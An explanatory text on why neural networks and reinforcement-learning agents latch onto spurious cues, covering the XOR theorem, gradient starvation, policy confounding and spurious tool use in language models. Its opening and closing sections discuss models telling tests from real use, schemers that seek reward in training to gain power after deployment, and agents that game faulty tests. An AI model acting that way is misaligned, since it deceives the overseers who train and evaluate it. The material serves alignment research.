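A developer can at least estimate how easily a model could tell test prompts from real ones by training a simple classifier on the same task. If the classifier succeeds, a large model could probably do the same. If it fails, the prompts may still differ in some combination of features that only the larger model picks up.

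## Predicting which factor a network learns first

In the coin game's training levels, the coin and the end wall are equally good guides to the right action. Which one a network learns to use depends partly on gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly changes the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Gradient descent influences this choice even in networks that learn from correct answers, and training with rewards adds further effects.

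Suppose a classifier has to output a label *y* of +1 or −1 and receives two factors, a causal one *c* = *y* and a spurious one *s* = 3*y*. Both predict the label perfectly, but the spurious one has three times the scale. The classifier computes

*f* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*

and answers with the sign of *f*. Its margin on an example is *m* = *yf*, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The usual loss, called logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η*q* to *w*₁ and 3η*q* to *w*₂, where *q* = 1/(1 + e^*m*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.

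If both weights start at zero, *w*₂ is always three times *w*₁. The spurious factor is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. If *s* changes sign in the test, the classifier is wrong every time.

Learning also slows as *q* falls, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one factor produces confident right answers, every weight changes about 75 times more slowly, including the weights of factors that the classifier has barely begun to use.

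### The XOR model

In real networks, factors also differ in how much computation they need. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither number predicts *y* alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number, *x*₃, is spurious. It equals *y* in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and −*y* in the remaining λ (the minority). All other numbers are noise.

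The network has two layers and *p* neurons:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*p*) Σ *a*ⱼ max(0, *w*ⱼ·*x*).

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once on the logistic loss. Training is online, meaning each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't succeed by memorizing them.

At the start, all outputs are close to zero, and every example affects the weights about equally. The average of *yx*₃ is 1 − 2λ, so the neurons immediately move towards *x*₃. The averages of *yx*₁ and *yx*₂ are zero, so a neuron moves towards the XOR rule only to the extent that its random starting weights already combine *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the right way.

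In the first phase, each neuron's weight on *x*₃ quickly takes the same sign as its output weight *a*. From then on its size grows at each step by roughly

η(|*w*_sp| + θ),

where *w*_sp is the weight on *x*₃ and θ is the scale of the starting weights. This is compound growth, so it is exponential. The weights for the XOR signal can also compound, but their constant term is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. After about log log *d* / η steps, the network's answer on almost every input is simply *x*₃.

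The second phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have large positive margins, so they hardly change the weights any more. Minority examples have large negative margins and still push almost at full strength, but there are very few of them. The weight on *x*₃ now changes by about

η*w*_sp(1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margins and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). This growth slows down but stays positive. The main term in the bound on signal growth contains the factor e^(−γ), so the signal stays close to its starting size.

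LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. This holds after about as many steps as would suffice to learn XOR if *x*₃ were absent. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so exceptions become vanishingly rare.
- The starting weights are small, below a certain power of 1/log *d*.
- Each batch has far more than *d* log⁶*d* / θ² examples.
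- The learning rate is well below 1/log³*d*, and the number of neurons lies between log⁵*d* and some power of *d*.

The theorem covers a limited period of training, so it does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

### What a constant share of exceptions changes

If λ stays constant as *d* grows, the proof for the first phase still applies, but the second phase is different. With λ = 0.1, the weight on *x*₃ stops growing when the margins reach log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At that point, each majority example pushes with strength 0.1 and each minority example with strength 0.9, so both groups have the same total strength (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). They push the spurious weight in opposite directions, so their effects on it cancel. But they push the XOR weights in the same direction, with a combined strength of 0.18, so the signal can keep growing.

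LaBonte and Muthukumar derive when the signal overtakes the spurious factor in an idealized single neuron. By their formula, if the signal weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 4.7 times as long when one example in a hundred is an exception as when one in ten is. If there are no exceptions, the signal never overtakes the spurious factor.

The evidence for whole networks comes from simulations with 100 inputs and usually ten neurons. When the correlation was weak enough, several neurons learned the signal around step 500. The network split into one group of neurons for the signal and another for *x*₃, and the second group persisted. There is still no full proof for this case.

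### Simplicity bias

Several partial explanations preceded the XOR theorem, and simplicity bias is the most general of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured a factor's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label from that factor as well as possible. A factor needs one piece if a single threshold separates the labels, and four if the labels alternate across five bands.

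Researchers trained networks on one single-threshold factor together with many five-band factors, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the single-threshold factor. Shuffling 249 five-band factors at once did not reduce their performance, while shuffling the single-threshold factor reduced it to chance. In another experiment, the single-threshold factor was right only 95% of the time and the five-band factors 100%. The networks still relied on the single-threshold factor and got about 95% of test examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when that factor was absent.

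Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that most of this evidence came from artificial data. They defined simplicity bias more generally and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. But according to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), complex features keep some of their influence when the simple feature is predictive only for certain subgroups.

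*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) connects which feature a network learns to the amount of data. A network behaves roughly as if it minimized the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes. Suppose the causal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut fails on 1% of examples, correcting it takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the causal rule needs fewer total bits after roughly 12,400 examples. If the shortcut fails on 10%, about 2,100 examples are enough. More data can also do harm, because it can lead the network to favor a complex but unreliable cue.

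### Gradient starvation

A second explanation concerns the shrinking of *q* in the opening example. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes almost no errors on the book, so it gets almost no gradient for learning chess.

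Formally, feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the trained network's response to *j*. There is a proof that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, but it treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks. The XOR result doesn't need that approximation, and its second phase shows much the same suppression.

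If starvation is the cause, preventing overconfidence should help, so Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs. On coloured digits whose link between colour and label was reversed in the test, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum set by label noise. The network still learned the colour, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. They tuned the penalty on the test environment, so the gain is better evidence that the mechanism matters than of what a developer could achieve without such data.

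### Geometric and statistical skew

A network can rely on a spurious factor even when the causal factor is just as simple and more reliable, and neither simplicity nor predictive power explains why. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this case with linear classifiers in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

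They call the first cause geometric skew. Fitting more images takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only causal features therefore needs large weights to fit everything. It can manage with smaller ones if it handles the majority with the spurious factor and fits only the few exceptions with causal features. Let *r* be the size of the causal weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the spurious factor is ±1, its weight *w*ₛ satisfies

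1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*ₛ ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

For *r* = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the factor then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to make a prediction with a margin of 1 wrong.

Statistical skew can occur even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious factor. If 90% of examples belong to the majority, the first training step moves the spurious weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps correct this, but after *t* steps the spurious share of the output has shrunk only like 1/log *t*, so going from a thousand steps to a million would halve it. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced data set and copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The networks relied more on the spurious factor, even though copies don't change which weights fit the data.

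Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, add that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary a lot. If each direction is measured in units of its own standard deviation, a direction with weight *v* adds *v*² divided by its variance to the squared norm that the classifier minimises. Whitening, which rescales and decorrelates the data so that all variances equal 1, removes this advantage. It improved robustness in simulations and on standard image and text benchmarks. It can't help in the opening example, where *c* and *s* always vary together and so form a single direction.

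### Availability against predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a factor's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier accounts often mixed the two. They made artificial data with two factors and made one more available relative to the other by increasing its scale or by passing the other through more layers of nonlinear transformation. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier to measure how much more the network relied on the available factor than the data justified.

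When both factors predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape. In bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognizing birds against misleading backgrounds.

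In their theory for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the factor with the larger product *a*μ has more influence, where *a* is the factor's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. A factor that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the weaker predictor needs only about 1.24 times the scale to have more influence. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold is not exact.

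Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, although scale alone determined the result in the opening example. Hermann and colleagues used factors that sometimes disagree, so the logistic loss has a single best set of weights, which a linear model can reach whatever the scales of the factors. In the opening example, the factors never disagree, so many combinations of weights fit equally well.

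A factor's availability can vary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned late because it had learned another shortcut first.

### Extractability in language models

A language model learns many features before a developer adapts it to a task, so the availability of those features depends on that earlier training. To measure this, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews positively if a target feature was present in the prompt and negatively otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the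 word "review" beside the rating.

They measured extractability by training a classifier to detect each feature from the model's internal representation and counting the bits needed to transmit the labels and the classifier. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. They also varied the evidence against the spurious feature, which is the share of training prompts that contained it without the target feature.

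With no such prompts, models usually did better on prompts that separated the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets needed more evidence before the model stopped treating the spurious feature as the target:

| Task | Share of contradicting prompts needed |
|---|---|
| The words "film" and "movie" | 1% |
| Rating above 6 out of 10 | 5% |
| Counting spaces | 50% |

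Even then, the models did not always learn the target. Training never included prompts with only the target, and results on such prompts were mixed. In the task with spaces, a high share of contradicting prompts apparently taught the model to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of features at a time and excluded runs in which training failed, so the percentages can't be used to estimate what a large model would need.

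### When the causal factor is learned but underweighted

A network that acts on a spurious factor may still have learned the causal one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background always matched the bird. When the test included mismatched backgrounds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. On a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%.

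Their remedy is to keep all layers except the last and train a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious factor is equally common. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

| Data set | Spurious factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
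| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell somewhat, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

This need not conflict with the claim that networks ignore complex factors, because the two findings concern different parts of the network. Shah and colleagues studied the output, while Kirichenko and colleagues trained new classifiers on the internal features, using pictures with a simple digit above a more complex image. When the digit always matched the label in training, the original networks misclassified every picture where it didn't match, but the new classifiers could usually recover the complex factor. They did poorly when the complex image was a photograph of a car or truck, but recovered the factor there too when the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training pictures.

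The XOR model suggests why exceptions to the spurious correlation matter. When they make up a constant share of the training data, simulated networks develop separate neurons for the signal, and a new last layer can weight those neurons more heavily. In the extreme case, with few or no exceptions, the signal weights stay near their random starting size, so a new last layer can recover little.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that a new classifier does better with features from all layers. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit comes mainly from the new data being better balanced. Retraining on data with the same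 imbalance brought no improvement. In the coin game, the method would therefore need levels in which the coin is away from the wall.

### Ranking the factors in a table

One can use these results to predict roughly which factors in a factor table a network will rely on, and later check the prediction by testing the trained agent.

1. For each pair of factors, count the training observations in which they call for different actions. The fewer there are, the longer a wrong choice can last, and for the coin and the wall there are none.
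2. Compare how much of the observation each factor changes. The end wall covers more of the screen than the coin, which favours the wall.
3. Check how much computation each factor needs. One that a linear model can read directly from the observation ranks above one that requires combining several parts of it.
4. If the network has already been trained on something else, freeze it and train a small classifier to detect each factor. The factors that need the fewest examples rank highest.
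5. Remove or randomize the top-ranked factor and repeat the comparison, since one shortcut can hide another.
6. If a spurious factor still ranks first, train a classifier for the causal factor on the network's features, using observations in which the two disagree. If it succeeds, retraining the last layer may be enough. If it fails, try earlier layers before retraining the whole network.

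## Working out which mechanism the reward favours

A mechanism is a rule inside the trained agent that leads from one or more factors to an action. In the coin game's training levels, running to the coin and running to the wall earn the same reward, because reward depends on what an agent does and not on why. More training in those levels therefore cannot make one mechanism earn more than the other.

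When the reward doesn't distinguish between two mechanisms, something else must determine which one the agent learns. A proxy goal is a goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues point out that a proxy goal can exist without the agent learning it. Whether the agent learns it depends mostly on inductive biases, which are the features of a network and its training algorithm that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Training with rewards adds its own biases to those of gradient descent.

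### Two mechanisms under one reward

A small invented example shows how the tie can break. In each level the coin lies on the left or the right. The agent picks a side once and earns 1 point if it picks the coin's side. It receives a coin signal of strength 1 and a wall signal of strength 3, each pointing to the side where that object is. In training both signals point the same way, and the agent picks the correct side with probability

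σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*_coin + 3*w*_wall.

The strengths are arbitrary, and the example is an illustration of a tendency, not a model of CoinRun.

The expected reward is σ(*z*). Its derivative is σ(1 − σ) with respect to *w*_coin and 3σ(1 − σ) with respect to *w*_wall. Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction of these derivatives, so weights that start at zero grow in the ratio 1 to 3. When *w*_coin is 0.4 and *w*_wall is 1.2, *z* is 0.4 + 3.6 = 4, and the agent goes to the coin 98% of the time. If we move the wall to the side opposite the coin, *z* becomes 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the agent goes to the coin only 4% of the time. A policy with *w*_coin = 4 and *w*_wall = 0 would have received the same expected reward in training, and would still go to the coin 98% of the time after the wall moved.

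So far this matches the classifier trained on correct answers, whose weights rose in the same ratio. The two kinds of training differ once the training set contains some distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the intended one. With the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to *z* is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 when the agent is confidently wrong. With expected reward it is σ(1 − σ), which is then close to 0. At *z* = −4 the two gradients are 0.982 and 0.0177, so the first is about 56 times as large. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule: the gradient of the log-probability of success is the gradient of the expected reward divided by the probability of success.

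Suppose one training level in ten is a distinguishing level and the policy so far relies almost entirely on the wall, so *z* is about 4 in ordinary levels and −4 in distinguishing ones. The table shows how strongly each group of levels pushes the weights. As in the XOR model, the two groups push the spurious weight (the wall's) in opposite directions and the causal weight (the coin's) in the same direction.

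| | Logistic loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push from ordinary levels | 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016 | 0.9 × 0.0177 = 0.016 |
| Push from distinguishing levels | 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.098 | 0.1 × 0.0177 = 0.002 |
| Wall's weight | Falls | Keeps rising |
| Combined push on the coin's weight | 0.114 | 0.018 |

With the logistic loss, one exception in ten levels is enough to make the wall's weight shrink. With expected reward, the wall's weight keeps growing, because greater confidence in the wall gains more reward in nine levels than it loses in the tenth. The coin's weight also grows, though at this point less than a sixth as fast, so the policy may eventually correct itself. A policy that always follows the wall already earns 90% of the possible reward, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such a policy can count as approximately optimal if distinguishing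 levels are rare enough.

### What exploration changes

The gradient at *z* = −4 is small because the agent rarely succeeds. It picks the coin's side with probability 0.018, and each time it does, the update has strength 0.982, as large as under the logistic loss. The gradient is the product of these two numbers. If the agent makes eight attempts at a distinguishing level, there is an 86% chance that they all fail, and then the reward gives no evidence that the other side was better.

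Exploration means trying actions that the current policy rarely chooses. If the agent picks a side at random in 10% of attempts, it reaches the coin about once in 15 attempts instead of once in 56. How much this helps depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms correct for the random choices by giving each success less weight, which makes the average gradient less noisy but no larger. Others learn the value of each action from all recorded attempts and can give the extra successes full weight.

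A common alternative is an entropy bonus, which adds a small reward for randomness. In the example, a bonus of weight β adds −β*z*σ(1 − σ) to the gradient. This term contains the same tiny factor σ(1 − σ), so with β = 0.01 the gradient at *z* = −4 grows by only 4%. An entropy bonus can stop a policy from becoming overconfident, but it does little to correct one that already is.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general version. If nearly all of a model's possible answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if that reward is poor. The same holds for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Three of the seven text data sets they examined contained many such prompts. Higher learning rates, more random sampling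 and entropy bonuses were not enough to fix the problem, but a short phase of training on correct answers helped. On some data sets, using correct answers for only 1% of the prompts gave 96% of the reward reached by using them for all prompts.

Another option is to give rare successes more weight. Relative to plain expected reward, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calculates a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for GRPO, a popular method for language models, where *p* is the probability of success. For *p* = 0.018 this is about 7.5. The paper's own method averages over the successful attempts instead of all attempts, giving a weight of about 14 for the same *p* with 16 attempts per prompt. In its image-classification test, plain policy-gradient training made almost no progress from a low initial success rate, while the logistic loss and the new method improved steadily. These experiments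 measured accuracy, not reliance on spurious factors, so it's an inference that the method would also help an agent that follows the wall.

### When the agent's own habits make a factor predictive

Suau and colleagues used small grid worlds to study policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only in the first cell and has to walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. It can remember past observations. Reaching the right goal earns 1 point, reaching the wrong one loses 1 point, and each step loses 0.1.

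Early in training the agent wanders, so its position is a poor guide to the signal's colour and it needs to remember the colour. Later it settles on two short paths, for example the upper one after green and the lower one after purple. Position now predicts the colour perfectly, and the network can stop using its memory of the signal without losing any reward. Under this policy, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. But if an experimenter puts the agent there, written do(position = green goal), the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

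To test this, the experimenters added ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide from one path to the other. PPO agents' scores in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their usual paths. The same pattern appeared in two other worlds. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key before opening a door, and the test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent can always see which row it is in, but it learns to ignore this because its usual path never leaves the top row. The test forces it into the bottom row.

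A second algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), did well in all three tests. It learns from a store of past experience, which mixes the behaviour of many earlier policies. When the store for the T-Maze held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's performance in the icy maze fell too, although continued exploration could prevent this. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze, but this was not enough in Key2Door. These worlds are deliberately simple, and the study does not establish how common the problem is in realistic settings.

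Because the habit forms late, an agent can pass a test halfway through training and fail it at the end. So it makes sense to test the final policy, and to start the agent in places it could reach but normally doesn't.

### How the advantage function weakens habits

*Breaking Habits* argues that a standard part of many policy-gradient methods already reduces policy confounding. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward expected after action *a* in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the average over the actions that the policy would take there. The advantage is the difference,

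*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Developers usually train on advantages because the updates are less noisy. Now suppose the network's internal representation Φ has dropped a factor, such as whether the agent has the key. The estimate of *V* then averages over states with and without the key, and the advantage becomes

*A* = (1 − *P*(*s*, *a* | Φ)) × (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_other),

where *P*(*s*, *a* | Φ) is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the network, and *Q*_other is the average value of the rest. The first factor shrinks the updates for common combinations and leaves those for rare ones nearly at full size.

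In Key2Door, an agent that represents only its position can't tell whether it has the key when it reaches the cell before the door. Moving right from that cell has a *Q*-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent acts at random, it has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the cell, and the advantage of moving right is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. If it takes the best action 90% of the time, it almost always has the key, and the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. Training on *Q*-values still reinforces the common success at full strength, while the rare failure produces no update because its value is 0. Training on advantages now barely reinforces the success and strongly discourages the failure, which pushes the network to keep track of the key.

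In the same three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on *Q*-values did poorly in the test versions. In the T-Maze, the *Q*-value agents eventually ignored the signal everywhere except in the first cell.

This seems to conflict with the earlier failures of PPO, which normally uses advantages. The proposed explanation is that most PPO programs normalize the advantages within each batch before updating the network, which removes the helpful scaling. This is plausible, because agents trained with normalization did fail the Key2Door test. Subtracting *V* does not change the exact gradient, so the effect also arises only because training uses limited samples. Larger batches helped the *Q*-value agents in two of the worlds but made little difference in the T-Maze. The paper makes no claim about complex environments and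 does not guarantee that the resulting representation is causal. Advantages can't distinguish the coin from the wall, because training contains no failures that would separate the two.

### Value estimates that reward recognizing the level

An agent needs an estimate of *V* to compute advantages, and many programs train one network to produce both this estimate and the policy. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) found that sharing a network in this way can make irrelevant features useful. Their example is two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which reaching the goal earns 10 points. Both levels begin in essentially the same situation, and the correct action in both is to move right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other.

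Most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, for example, the goal is worth about 7.9 points at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one. The agent cannot tell from the visible obstacles how long the level is, but the background is black in the short level and blue in the long one. A network can therefore improve its value estimate by associating black with higher value, although the background has no effect on the best action. If the policy shares that network, it may start to depend on the background too.

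The evidence fits this account. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost steadily towards the end of a level, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Across training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, agents with less accurate value estimates did better on new levels. The number of training levels affects both value accuracy and performance on new levels, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the results of changing the network.

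Separating the two networks works badly on its own because the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy for the policy network to learn good visual features from it. Raileanu and Fergus trained the policy network to predict advantages as well, and used a second network to predict values. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100 on the 16 Procgen games, this method scored 162 on unseen levels, and 164 with an extra penalty on features that reveal how far a level has progressed. A version whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages did worse in the four games tested, even though it also had a separate value network.

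The evidence is mixed. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a report that teaching the policy network to predict values can improve generalization in some agents. It also describes a useful check, measuring how easily one can identify the current training level from the network's features. One has to examine the policy's features separately, because Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's policy and its value estimate can follow different proxies.

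### Frequent rewards on the way

Rewards that come only at the end of a long task are hard to learn from, so developers often add smaller ones along the way. Suppose the coin game also gave 0.1 points for every tile the figure moved to the right. An untrained agent would earn some of these points in nearly every attempt, long before it first reached a coin, so a mechanism for running right would already be strong by then. That mechanism would also have brought the agent to the coin, so the 10 points for the coin would strengthen it further.

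The extra points also change the task. The agent now earns reward for moving right wherever the coin is, so an agent that runs past a coin may be maximizing the reward the developer specified.

A proxy can have the same early advantage without any extra reward if the agent makes progress towards it more often. Langosco and colleagues note that a proxy may be denser than the intended goal, meaning it gives more frequent feedback, and that an agent with limited experience may even earn more true reward by learning the proxy. In one of their games, which rewarded opening chests, agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

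The frequency of rewards may not fully explain the advantage of running right. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which learning is slow when few outcomes earn a reward, rather than when rewards come at few moments. If this carries over to games, running right has an advantage mainly because even clumsy attempts take the agent some way to the right. In the same model, variation between episodes can also create an implicit curriculum that avoids an exponential slowdown.

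### A language model that searched when it saw a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding correct final answers affects which tools a model chooses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where web search helps, and half were maths problems, where running Python code helps. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and the choice of tool had no direct effect on the reward.

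In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a line that looked like a web index entry, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook, suggested programming. After training, the researchers gave the model the same test questions with and without the cue. This is a counterfactual test because only the cue differs between the two versions.

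When the search cues had accompanied the factual questions in training, they led the model to search on maths problems. The table gives search rates on DeepMath, the source of the maths problems used in training, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems the model had not trained on.

| Cue | Maths problems | Without cue | With cue | Increase in points | Increase after training with a penalty |
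|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Web index line | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20.1 | 0.1 |

The programming cues had no comparable effect. When the maths problems in training carried those cues, the use of Python on factual questions rose by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in models trained without any cue. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. During the 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

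The researchers also swapped the cues to test whether the programming cues were weaker. Search cues on maths problems still produced no meaningful increase in Python use. Programming cues on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. Learning to use the tool therefore seems necessary, but the cue also has to fit the tool.

The two-mechanism example suggests why learning matters. If the right tool raises the chance of a correct answer by *r*, both gradients are multiplied by *r*. So when a tool brings no extra reward, training strengthens neither the question's link to the tool nor the cue's. But the experiment compares only one task the model learned with one it didn't, so other differences between the tasks could also contribute.

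The cue's effect also shrank as the correlation weakened. When every training question with the answer-tag cue was factual, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were factual and zero when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% may shift if the experiment is repeated.

### Why a harmless extra action survives

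A reward on final answers removes an unnecessary search only if the search makes the answer worse. With the web index line, searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the cue. The model can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. (With the answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K was almost 12 points lower, so not every cue was this harmless.)

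If the model searches with probability *p*, the gradient on that choice is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in reward between searching and not searching. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and searching lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.02. The gradient is then 0.24 × (−0.02), or about −0.005, which noise can easily hide. Subtracting 0.5 points for the unnecessary search changes the gradient to 0.24 × (−0.52), or about −0.125, which is 26 times as strong.

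Yang and colleagues used a penalty of this size during training, deducting 0.5 points for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary for answering the question. The penalty removed nearly all of the effect, and accuracy on the maths problems was similar to or higher than that of models trained without a cue.

It's less clear how the penalty worked. In these runs all the cued training questions were factual, so the penalty never applied to a search on a cued maths problem. The judge may have marked searches as unnecessary when the model could answer a factual question from memory, which would have weakened the link between cue and reward. The model may also have learned to search less in general. The published results for the penalty cover only maths problems, on which a model that never searched would appear perfect. Anyone who adopts the method should also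 check accuracy on questions that do need a search.

### The behavioural selection model

In a more capable AI system, the competing mechanisms may include motivations, such as wanting to follow instructions or wanting a high reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a general way to think about which mechanisms training favours. They define a "cognitive pattern" as any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, those are the rewarded actions.

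To apply the model, one draws a causal graph from the AI's actions to their consequences. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. The reward determines which patterns still have influence once developers deploy the agent. One then asks which motivations would lead to the most highly rewarded behaviour. Three kinds do equally well:

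- Fitness-seekers want the reward itself, or want to keep their influence.
- Schemers want something that they can achieve only after deployment, such as long-term power, and seek reward in training as a means to it.
- Kludges combine several narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

The motivation the developer intended may earn less reward than another. If some tests are wrong, an agent motivated to write correct code scores lower than one motivated to pass every test.

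All three kinds can behave identically in training, as the coin and wall mechanisms can, so predicting which one training will produce requires further assumptions, which Mallen and Shlegeris call priors. A simplicity prior may favour a single general motivation over a kludge, while a speed prior may favour a kludge because simple habits need less reasoning. The text an AI learned from before reinforcement learning also has a large influence. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to produce the most rewarded motivation automatically, since many current AIs probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward.

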